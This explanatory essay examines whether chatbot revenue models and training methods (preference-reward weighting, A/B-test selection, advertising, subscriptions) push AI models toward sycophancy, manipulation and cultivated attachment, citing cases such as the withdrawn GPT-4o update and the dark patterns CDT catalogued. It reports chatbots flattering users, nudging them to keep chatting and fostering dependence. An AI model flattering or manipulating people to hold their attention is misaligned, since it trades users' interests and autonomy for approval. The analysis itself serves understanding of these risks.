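# Whether AI developers have incentives to make models that persuade or cultivate followers, and how that would be detected

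## How chatbots are trained, tested and paid for

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than a billion people a week. People ask these systems about code and homework, and also about their marriages, their health and what to do with their lives.

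Chatbots are expensive to build and run, and companies have to recover the money from their customers. Some critics conclude that developers have a reason to make models that flatter people, talk them into things or make them emotionally attached, and perhaps even win something like a following. Others answer that customers pay for usefulness, or that flattery is an unintended result of training. Much of the disagreement depends on how a model comes to behave as it does, who decides that a new version is ready, and what the company sells.

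### Training and reward signals

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, called pre-training, the network predicts each next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the errors. After weeks or months, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. So developers next fine-tune it on good replies to a range of requests, written by people or older models, and it learns to produce similar replies.

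The model then goes through preference training, in which it learns from judgements of which answers are better. These may come from paid raters, ordinary users or other models. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of several answers raters would prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Another method, direct preference optimization, needs less computing because it skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

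Preference training uses far less computation than pre-training, but it can change a model's answers a lot. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that pre-training the largest base model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. Fine-tuning on examples took 4.9 and preference training took 60, which is under 2 per cent of the pre-training figure. Yet raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the plain base model with 175 billion. There were about 40 raters, mostly English speakers, so the result reflects a fairly narrow set of tastes. Preference also does not track knowledge closely. In another experiment Türkoğlu describes, training on selected conversations raised a model's score on a chat test but barely changed its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

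More recently, developers have added a round of reinforcement learning that scores answers by a rule, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat this as a separate branch from learning on human feedback, suited to tasks where an answer is right or wrong. It can work very well on such tasks. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a mathematics competition during this kind of training. No comparable rule exists for whether advice about a marriage was good, so in conversations like that the score still has to come from a person's judgement or a model's imitation of it.

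Any such score is a reward signal, and companies combine several. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI adds that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the trained model's behaviour.

An invented example shows how much the weights given to quality and user approval can matter. A user with two months' savings writes that they are about to quit their job to write a novel, and asks whether this is a good plan. Answer A calls the plan brave and encourages them to go ahead. Answer B says that two months' savings will not cover a first draft and suggests keeping the job for now. An expert rates A at 0.3 for quality and B at 0.8, while a program that predicts thumbs-up clicks gives A 0.9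 and B 0.5. If quality makes up 80 per cent of the total score and predicted clicks the rest, A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.74, so training pushes the model slightly towards answers like B. If quality makes up only 30 per cent, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.59, so training favours answers like A. A scores higher whenever the quality weight is below about 44 per cent. This can happen without the developer intending to reward flattery, and a developer who never compares the two answers may not notice.

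Raters and users judge a chatbot's answer when they read it, but whether its advice to quit a job was wise emerges a year later, when the company is no longer collecting feedback on the answer. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that chatbots should offer a mode built around users' long-term well-being, describes this as a credit-assignment problem. Delayed outcomes are sparse and noisy, so training follows momentary approval, which is plentiful.

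### How a new version reaches users

A trained model is only a candidate for release. In May 2025, OpenAI described what happened to a candidate for ChatGPT at that time, after engineers had tested many small changes separately and merged them into one model.

OpenAI first ran offline tests, which were fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, without users. Experienced staff then talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch oddities the automated tests had missed. Next, the company ran safety checks, aimed mostly at harm by malicious users, and a failure could block a launch. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of randomly chosen users and comparing them with those who kept the old one. OpenAI says it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side,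 and usage patterns.

After training and testing, people decided whether to launch the model. The evidence could conflict. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because user figures were good, even though some testers were uneasy, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

"Usage patterns" can include engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, which a company might count in messages or minutes. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Neither is a reliable measure of quality. A user who gets the right answer at once sends one message, and a user who gets a muddled answer may send five, so a worse model can increase engagement at first and then lose the user within days. Poor answers are less likely to raise retention, but users can return out of habit or affection as well as satisfaction.

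A/B tests can also shape a model's behaviour, even when no usage figures enter its training. Suppose a team builds ten candidates over a year and each time keeps whichever version brings more people back. Although no single answer was scored for engagement, the surviving model still carries whatever traits kept people returning, good or bad, because the team discarded the versions that lacked them. A search of the reward signals alone would miss this influence. Bengio and colleagues also describe developers gathering user feedback and performance figures after release and fine-tuning the model again.

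### Ways of earning money

OpenAI names four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, advertising, sales to businesses, and usage-based fees from programmers who build the model into their own products. Companion apps, which offer a character to talk to as a friend or partner, combine several of these. All four sources depend on people using the product, but the kind of use that brings in money differs between them.

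With a flat monthly subscription, revenue depends on whether customers renew. Extra messages from a subscriber bring in no more revenue and use computing power, which is one reason companies cap usage. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes the price, message limit and amount of advertising in ChatGPT's plans as linked choices, since a free user could avoid adverts by paying or by accepting fewer messages a day. The benefit of longer conversations to a subscription business is therefore less obvious than the benefit of renewals.

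Advertising rewards volume more directly, since each conversation is another place to show an advert. But when advertisers pay per click or per purchase, as in most ChatGPT campaigns, the developer earns much more from conversations close to a buying decision than from idle chatter.

Businesses often pay for AI models according to how much they use them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic earned that sum in the first half of 2026 from usage-based fees and subscriptions, with no advertising. Under usage-based pricing, revenue rises with use and has no ceiling. But the buyer is usually a firm that checks its bill and wants a task done, so a model that pads its work or flatters the staff gives that firm a reason to try a competitor. Anderson and colleagues nonetheless count usage-based pricing among the pressures to keep people talking,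 and they may well be right about individuals who pay by the message.

The link between use and revenue is closest in companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of six such apps, describes them as earning money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts, with revenue depending directly on engagement. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that every app it evaluated had its own virtual currency, which users spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. These currencies obscure how much users are paying and leave "loose change" in their accounts, which gives them a reason to return. One app, Linky, sold random draws of collectible cards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Character.ai has 20 million monthly users and that young people spend an average of 80 minutes a day on it. In September 2025, the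 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai's maker, to explain how they "monetize user engagement".

### Sycophancy, persuasion, manipulation, attachment and followers

A chatbot might do several different things to keep people using it, and critics sometimes conflate them. The example of the would-be novelist with two months' savings is enough to show how they differ.

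Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, when an honest answer would differ. Answer A, which called the plan brave, is sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that a reply must meet to count as sycophantic. The user must have given some cue about what they believe or want, the reply must shift towards that cue, and the shift must make the reply less truthful or less critical, for instance by leaving out a correction. If the novelist had mentioned two years' savings and a signed contract, the same reply could have been honest agreement. A warm reply isn't necessarily sycophantic, since it can admire the ambition and still bring up the savings.

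*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes two sycophantic behaviours, agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user directly. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. Without that check, a tester could label a model sycophantic when it did not know the right answer.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Answer B attempts fair persuasion, because it tries to move the user off the plan by giving a reason the user can check. Sycophancy works in the other direction, with the model moving towards the user's view instead of trying to change it. Both can increase use, because people may return to a chatbot that praises them, and a persuasive chatbot can talk someone into staying another hour or buying a more expensive subscription. The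 two overlap slightly, since praise for a shaky plan can also change what the user believes by making them more confident in it.

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or hiding relevant facts, instead of by giving reasons. The chatbot would be manipulating the novelist if it said that real writers never hesitate and falsely claimed that a paid writing coach inside the app was available only tonight. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, classes manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, the part that bypasses a person's reasoning. It argues that manipulation wrongs the person even when it fails, because the attempt disrespects their ability to decide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as overlapping with persuasion instead of being a subset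 of it, but makes a similar distinction, based on whether the influence works through reasons a person can consciously evaluate.

Flattery can be a tool of manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour, includes a strategy of unrealistic praise and exaggerated empathy, which it counts when the model's reasoning contains a goal that the praise is meant to advance. "You have a rare talent" could therefore be sycophancy in one conversation and manipulation in another, and the user could not tell which from the words on the screen.

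Attachment is a user's emotional bond with a chatbot or with its persona, the character it presents in conversation. The novelist might come back every night because the chatbot seems to believe in the book, and grieve when an update changes its voice. Attachment can arise without any trick, but companies can still profit from it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) documents companion behaviours that draw on people's drive to build relationships, and argues that these behaviours make manipulative charging possible.

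"Follower" is the least settled of these terms. A useful definition is a user who promotes, defends or obeys a model, its character or its maker more than the model's usefulness explains. A novelist who recommends a good editing tool to friends is a satisfied customer, but one who obeys a chatbot's instruction to quit a job, and then campaigns online against anyone who criticises the chatbot, has become a follower. A user can also be deeply attached to a chatbot in private without being a follower in this sense.

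### The chain in dispute

The claim that commercial pressure produces such models is really a chain of five claims:

1. The company's revenue depends on use.
2. The company measures that use.
3. The measure influences training or launch decisions.
4. The model's behaviour changes as a result.
5. The changed behaviour affects users.

Anderson and colleagues write that pricing, retention goals and interface metrics reward interactions that keep users engaged. That covers most of the chain, but each link can fail separately. A flat-rate subscriber who doubles their messages costs the company money, which weakens the first link. The third link is missing if a company counts messages for billing and planning its data centres but never shows the figures to the people who train the model. Where the third link holds, the change in behaviour may still be harmless, since more accurate answers can also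 bring people back. And a model can grow more flattering without greatly affecting people who ask it only for spreadsheet formulas.

The word "incentive" is confusing because people use it in three senses. It can mean that the company would gain from a behaviour. It can mean that staff act on that gain, for example by setting a target for daily minutes of use and choosing the versions that meet it. Or it can mean that training rewards the behaviour, whether or not anyone intends it, as the invented scores rewarded answer A once the weight on thumbs-up clicks was large enough.

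An incentive in one of these senses can exist without the others. A company could stand to gain from users' attachment but forbid its staff to pursue it. A non-profit that earns nothing from its chatbot could train it on thumbs-up clicks and end up with a model that flatters users. Each sense also requires different evidence. Price lists and accounts bear on the first, internal targets and launch memos on the second, and reward data and training experiments on the third. Proof that a company profits from long conversations does not show that anyone there acted on that incentive, and a flattering model is weak evidence that its developer planned for it to flatter.

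## The view that commercial pressure rewards engagement and attachment

Some former OpenAI staff and outside critics think a company that depends on people coming back will end up with a chatbot that is good at bringing them back, even when this is bad for them. They disagree about how deliberate this is. Some accuse companies of designing chatbots to hold people's attention, while others think ordinary product decisions would have the same effect even if nobody at the company wanted it.

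### What former staff and critics allege

Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, accused AI companies of intentionally trying to "juice engagement" with chatbots that keep nagging users instead of giving useful answers, according to NDTV's *Instagram Co-Founder Slams AI Companies For 'Juicing Engagement' Through Chatbots*. He said some were "going down the rabbit hole" that consumer companies had gone down before. Systrom helped build one of those companies, so his comparison deserves some weight, but his claim about intent is still an inference from how chatbots behave.

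The former OpenAI staff draw on what they saw happen with Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, trace the worry back to 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was selling Replika access to its language model. Many users fell in love with their companions, and Replika later began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing in forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

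Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and some others thought it was risky, while their opponents thought adults should be free to do what they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually parted ways. "Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks," Krueger told reporters, adding that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

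Krueger's accusation about what OpenAI knew is easier to support than Systrom's about what companies want. The Replika episode also shows a company charging for something its users had become attached to. But Replika sold companionship, so the episode alone doesn't show that the makers of general-purpose chatbots face the same pressure.

### From competition to retention

That argument starts with how easily customers can leave. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen writes that large language models all work in similar ways and are "quite interchangeable", so a better model from a competitor may tempt people to switch. Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit in Washington, and previously worked on AI policy at Meta.

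A company could keep its customers by being more helpful than its rivals, but this is hard. Its rivals' models also keep improving, so a lead may not last. And where no rule can check an answer, as with personal advice, the company cannot easily tell which of two versions is more helpful.

Retention is much easier to measure than helpfulness, since the company only has to count returning accounts, and it is more closely tied to revenue. OpenAI treats returning users as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, which they often are. Critics argue that a team with a good measure of retention and a poor measure of helpfulness will tend to keep any change that raises retention, however it does so.

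Some of those means are harmless, like a faster reply or a correct sum, but others do little for the user. A chatbot can agree with people to avoid annoying them, or end a complete answer with an offer to say more. It can guess instead of admitting ignorance, to keep the user from asking a competitor. It can encourage a lonely user to treat it as a friend, or recommend its maker's paid plan for something a rival offers free.

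In her introduction to Bogen's essay, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that she expects companies to keep personalising their chatbots, partly to make them more useful and partly to "lock users into their ecosystems". Bogen adds that this "stickiness" appeals to companies even if they never sell an advert.

The argument's last step needs the most support. The argument holds if flattering people is an easier way to keep them than helping them, but it mostly fails if better answers win more loyalty for the same effort. Competition alone doesn't determine which is true.

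### The CDT catalogue of dark patterns

In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a CDT report, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) looked for ways chatbots might work against their users. A dark pattern is a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may undermine a person's autonomy or well-being, such as making a website's cookies easy to accept but tedious to refuse. The researchers collected patterns described in earlier studies of websites, games and other technology, and kept those that could apply to chatbots. They then worked out how each might appear in conversation and looked for examples in current products.

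Researchers identified 37 patterns in chatbots across five areas: data collection, misleading information, engagement, false emotional connection, and selling. Several of the engagement patterns resemble those in social media. Instead of an endless feed, ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with another question or suggestion, and ChatGPT has used teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion. ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for "keep chatting", while the option to leave was small, plain text reading "This was helpful".

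Michal Luria, who co-wrote the CDT report, told 404 Media in *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* that the incentives behind dark patterns "haven't changed, so neither have the patterns themselves". The report itself is more careful. In it, Joshi and colleagues say that a pattern can emerge from a model's statistical output without any designer meaning to deceive. They also take the differences in patterns between platforms as a sign that design choices matter. That seems reasonable, though platforms also differ in their users and training data.

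The report is a catalogue, so it cannot show how common these behaviours are. Its examples include the researchers' own short conversations with chatbots, which they present as indicative because the same prompt may get a different reply. They had no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments, and they had not seen a chatbot company demand payment to avoid a loss, such as the deletion of a character the user had grown fond of.

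Some entries are also ambiguous. When a user asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the rooms, as a human decorator would have. The report lists this among patterns that draw out personal data, though it notes that such questions can be helpful. The catalogue establishes that chatbots have many ways to keep people using them and that companies already use some of these, but not whether they result from pressure to retain users.

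### A/B tests as a form of selection

A/B tests can favour retention even when it plays no part in training, as the earlier example of ten candidates showed. This can happen even when an update isn't meant to affect engagement, because almost any change to a large model has side effects. A new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, affects how the model processes every request. An update meant to improve the model's coding might therefore also make it slightly warmer or slightly more likely to agree with users.

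If a company releases only the updates that do well on usage, side effects that bring people back will tend to survive, even if nobody designed them. This resembles natural selection, which needs only variation and a filter. It also resembles a crude kind of reinforcement learning in which an update gets a reward of one if it passes and zero if it fails.

People who make this argument concede that A/B testing selects only weakly for engagement and attachment. One yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, whereas preference training uses enormous numbers of judgements. In late 2025, proponents doubted that A/B testing had shaped models much yet. They expected its influence to grow, partly because OpenAI had bought Statsig, the maker of an A/B testing platform, that September. They also guessed, from how software firms usually work, that companies watch retention and engagement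 most closely in these tests.

Even weak selection can add up. In an illustrative example with invented starting numbers, a team builds five candidates for each update and releases the one with the highest retention. If retention is normally distributed among the candidates, the best of the five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

Now suppose that flattery and retention have a correlation of 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The winner's expected flattery is the correlation multiplied by its advantage in retention:

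0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations above the average candidate.

If the next five candidates vary around that winner in the same way, the second update adds another 0.35, and five updates add about 1.75. The model would then be more flattering than roughly 96 per cent of the candidates in the first round, even though no one intended this. The result is the same whether flattery itself brings people back or only accompanies something else that does, such as a chattier style.

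This result depends on several assumptions. The relationship between flattery and retention has to be a straight line, which holds if the two follow a joint normal distribution. Each round has to supply fresh variation, and the changes have to add up from one update to the next. The test also has to measure retention accurately. The rise is smaller when some of these conditions fail:

| Change to the example | Average rise in flattery after five updates, in standard deviations |
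|---|---|
| No change | 1.75 |
| Two candidates per update instead of five | 0.85 |
| Half the variance in measured retention is chance | 1.23 |
| Every update starts again from the original model | 0.35 |
| Flattery and retention are unrelated | 0 |

Other failures are harder to quantify. If the candidates don't follow a bell curve, the best of five may be more or less than 1.16 standard deviations above the average. If successive candidates become more alike, each round has less variation to select from. Flattery may bring people back only until they find it ridiculous, as many did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Past that point, the correlation between flattery and return visits would turn negative, and the same tests would favor less flattery.

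The size of the effect also depends on how much the candidates vary. Suppose flattery is measured by how often a model endorses a bad plan. If the standard deviation among candidates is 2 percentage points, a rise of 1.75 standard deviations is 3.5 points, which users might notice. If it is 0.2 points, the same rise is about a third of a point, which hardly anyone would notice.

The figure of 1.75 is also only an average. With a correlation of 0.3, most of the variation in flattery is unrelated to retention, so each company's result would depend heavily on luck. About one in five companies following this procedure would end its five updates with a less flattering model than it started with. A single release, whether flattering or blunt, is therefore weak evidence for or against selection. A steady drift over dozens of updates would be stronger evidence, and companies do make many changes.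 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, went through 92 changes in October 2025 alone.

### What advertising adds

Advertising lets a company earn money from free users' conversations, which otherwise only cost it money. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans in the United States. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* connects the decision to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of the year.

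OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published on 5 October, says that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published later that month, says that more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns and that the adverts are available in 89 countries.

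ChatGPT's advertising system chooses adverts to suit the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that uses several turns of conversation to infer what a user wants. The system then holds an auction among advertisers and shows the sponsored result. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it may also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI labels the adverts, keeps them separate from the answers and says they do not influence what ChatGPT tells people.

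OpenAI has since been trying new advertising formats. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes picture adverts that would initially appear to some American users while ChatGPT was generating an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an advert talk to a chatbot that a business has paid for. The business presumably wants to make a sale, so it has a clear incentive to make the chatbot persuasive, and the chatbot talks much as ChatGPT does.

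Advertising rewards volume, and it also gives the company another reason to keep its users, because a longer record of a user's interests helps the system choose an advert they will click. Memory that keeps a user from leaving can therefore also make that user worth more to advertisers.

Falling advert prices could increase the pressure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reports that the price of a thousand advert views on ChatGPT fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. At the lower price, OpenAI has to show 2.4 times as many adverts to earn the same amount.

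OpenAI has reportedly told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue within four years, according to the trade publication AdExchanger, and Stan asks whether adverts alone could bring in that much by 2030. That would be a hundred times the August rate, which came to less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. New countries and new users could supply some of the growth, but there aren't enough people in the world to supply all of it, so OpenAI would also have to earn far more from each person, through more use, more adverts per conversation or more effective adverts.

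Only the first of these rewards engagement itself, and OpenAI says it is aiming for the last. It describes its measurement tools as a way to be accountable for real results "rather than impressions alone", which is consistent with campaigns where advertisers mostly pay per click or purchase.

OpenAI's placement rules weaken the link between advertising revenue and attachment in particular. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, the system checks whether a conversation is suitable for adverts and helps keep them out of emotionally vulnerable ones. If the rules work, the conversations in which people grow most attached earn little or nothing from adverts directly. They could still earn money indirectly, since someone who confides in ChatGPT may well return to ask about running shoes. NYU Stern doubts that such safeguards will last, citing the technology industry's "long and storied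 history" of putting advertising revenue ahead of ethics. That history is a fair reason for suspicion, but it largely concerns what other companies did, not OpenAI.

### Whether chatbots are like social media

Systrom, Luria and Bogen all argue from the history of social media, which some people think is a poor comparison. Facebook is valuable to its users because their friends are there. Someone who dislikes it gains little by moving to a better network alone, so people stay for years on a service they resent. A chatbot has no such network effect. It works equally well whether or not a user's friends use it, so the user can switch without persuading anyone else to.

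On this view, computer games are a better comparison. Some games use manipulative tricks and make a lot of money from a minority of players. But people who dislike one game can easily play another, and small studios that avoid the tricks do well. Manipulative chatbots might also face a backlash and lose customers to kinder ones. A supportive chatbot could even help lonely people find company elsewhere, because they can talk to it about wanting that.

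The objection is right about network effects, at least for now. Joshi and colleagues note that ChatGPT has begun offering ways to find friends who also use it, so companies may try to create network effects. But memory can also make a product hard to leave. A chatbot with two years of information about someone's job, health and family can give advice that a new one cannot. Bogen suspects that companies collect this information partly to discourage customers from leaving. Users could in principle take their history to a competitor, so how hard it is to switch depends a good deal on how easy companies make it to export that history.

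Users can't transfer their attachment from one model to another. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user quoted by Joshi and colleagues called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". The case shows that people can become so attached to one model that switching to a substitute feels like a loss, regardless of which model their friends use. But OpenAI retired the model anyway, which would have been foolish for a company interested only in exploiting attachment.

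Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with work, study or other practical tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One remote worker described relying on Claude as a "pseudo friend". Some participants recognised that they had become dependent, or that the chatbot was taking their side too readily, but kept using it.

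Their reasons were partly that the chatbot was always available and never seemed to judge them, and partly money and loneliness. One participant had given up therapy because of the cost, and another wanted a person to talk to but had no one. These people stayed because they lacked alternatives, which no chatbot company had caused. Vecchione and colleagues call the systems engagement-optimised, but interviews with users cannot show what a developer optimised for. Because the study recruited people for their emotional use of chatbots, it also cannot show how common such attachment is.

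The study helps reconcile the seemingly conflicting claims that chatbots are easy to replace and that they are hard to leave. Someone who asks for an occasional recipe can switch and lose nothing, which gives companies a reason to look for ways to hold people. But a person who has confided in the same chatbot every night for a year has much more to lose, so a company can make their experience somewhat worse without losing them.

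## The views that usefulness pays better and that flattery is unintended

A company may earn more by making a better chatbot, even if a slightly worse one could keep its loneliest users. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they expect to make money by helping people. Other people doubt that commercial motives explain much of chatbots' flattery, and blame training methods that nobody fully controls. Someone could hold both views, since the first is about what a company gains from flattery and the second about how a model comes to flatter.

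### OpenAI's stated aims

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* in August 2025, about three months after it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI writes that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," and points to ChatGPT Agent, which can book a doctor's appointment while the user does something else.

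OpenAI's commercial reasoning is that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will "subscribe for the long haul". Although it plays down another usage figure, the company says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

Besides adding the break reminder, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would stop telling users whether to leave a boyfriend and would help them think the question through instead. That October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also reported that an update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, had cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Such work is better evidence of good faith than a statement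 of aims, because it costs money and might reduce use. However, OpenAI set the standard itself, and an 80 per cent cut would still leave a fifth of the bad responses.

When OpenAI announced adverts in January 2026, it published principles promising to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers, to keep users' conversations private from advertisers, and to always offer a paid version without adverts. OpenAI also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. The statement about time matters more than it did in August 2025 because OpenAI can now earn money when free users spend longer in ChatGPT.

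### Engagement and reliance in the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the company's public rules for its models' behaviour. In the October 2025 version, the company said it would not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It also asked the model to support people's ties to the wider world, even when someone treated it as a companion.

A year later, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the rules around five values. Of these, human agency bears most directly on reliance. It means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). ChatGPT would clearly fail that standard if a user could no longer decide anything without asking it.

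The new rules also address flattery. The model may argue for one side when a user asks it to, but it shouldn't take a side merely because it guesses the user would like to hear it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and warns against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

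These rules leave gaps. OpenAI retired most of its guidance on style, and its models are now supposed to adapt their style to what people prefer, so a model could stay accurate while adopting whatever tone a user finds most gratifying. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" them. The rules cover how a model should behave, but a manager choosing between two models that both follow them could still pick the one with higher user retention.

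### Anthropic's pledge

In *Claude is a space to think*, a post that Vice dates to 4 February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of adverts. The post gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. A chatbot without adverts would look into things such as stress and habits, but one with adverts would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic thinks even adverts kept separate from the answers would be harmful, because they would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return.

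It writes that those figures "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful". This conflicts with OpenAI's view that return visits are a sign of usefulness.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, takes a similar position. The January 2026 version says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good and not out of compulsion. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere.

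The pledge was also good marketing. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes the Super Bowl campaign that Anthropic launched around the same time, with scenes titled "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic gave up relatively little by forgoing ads, because it already earned its money from business contracts and subscriptions. Still, a company doesn't buy Super Bowl ads about a promise unless it expects customers to care, so the campaign is some evidence that trust attracts customers.

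Anthropic could still change its mind about adverts, and says only that it would be open about its reasons. Doing without adverts also removes only one motive for seeking return visits, since Anthropic still needs its subscribers to renew.

### What a long conversation costs

A flat subscription gives a company a reason to get the job done quickly. A language model has to take account of the whole conversation when it writes each reply, so late replies cost more than early ones. Suppose that each question and its answer add 500 fragments of text. The model handles 500 × *n* fragments at the *n*th exchange, and the total for a conversation of *n* exchanges is

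500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

A model processes 5,000 fragments of text over four exchanges and 39,000 over twelve, so a conversation three times as long involves processing nearly eight times as much text. Companies reduce the work by storing and reusing intermediate results, but a long conversation still costs more than a short one.

A flattering model could be worth the extra cost if it kept people subscribing for longer. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, costs $5 a month to serve and has a 10 per cent chance of cancelling each month. On average, this subscriber stays for ten months and brings in $150 after costs. If flattery makes the subscriber talk so much that serving them costs $10 a month, the company's monthly margin falls from $15 to $10, and the subscriber has to stay for an average of fifteen months to bring in the same $150. The monthly chance of cancelling would have to fall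 to about 6.7 per cent for the company to earn as much as before.

A compliment at the start of an answer adds almost nothing to computing costs, so it pays for itself if it prevents even a few cancellations. Computing costs therefore give a subscription company good reason not to waste people's time, but do little to discourage flattery.

### Business customers

Firms that buy AI for work have more reason than individuals to punish flattery, and are better able to. The manager who pays for a tool is often not the person it praises. Mistakes also hurt the firm. If a model approves a programmer's faulty payment code because the programmer sounded confident, customers will soon complain. Few people could test advice about their marriage, but a careful business buyer can give two competing models fifty old cases with known answers and see which one agrees with users' errors.

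Consumers and businesses can react differently to the same launch. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and immediately cut off access to GPT-4o and other older models, it set off the largest user backlash in the company's history. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that revenue from its API, the service through which programmers build on its models, roughly doubled in the first 48 hours. GPT-5 was clearly better at coding, so the increase fits the idea that businesses pay for competence. But two days only gives businesses time to try a new model, which is too soon to decide whether to keep it.

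If everyone used the same model, businesses that insist on useful answers over flattery would protect consumers as well. But companies can tune separate versions. OpenAI explained after the sycophancy episode that ChatGPT ran on its own custom version of GPT-4o. Some businesses may also want a model that flatters. A shop, for example, might be happy for its chatbot to compliment customers on their taste.

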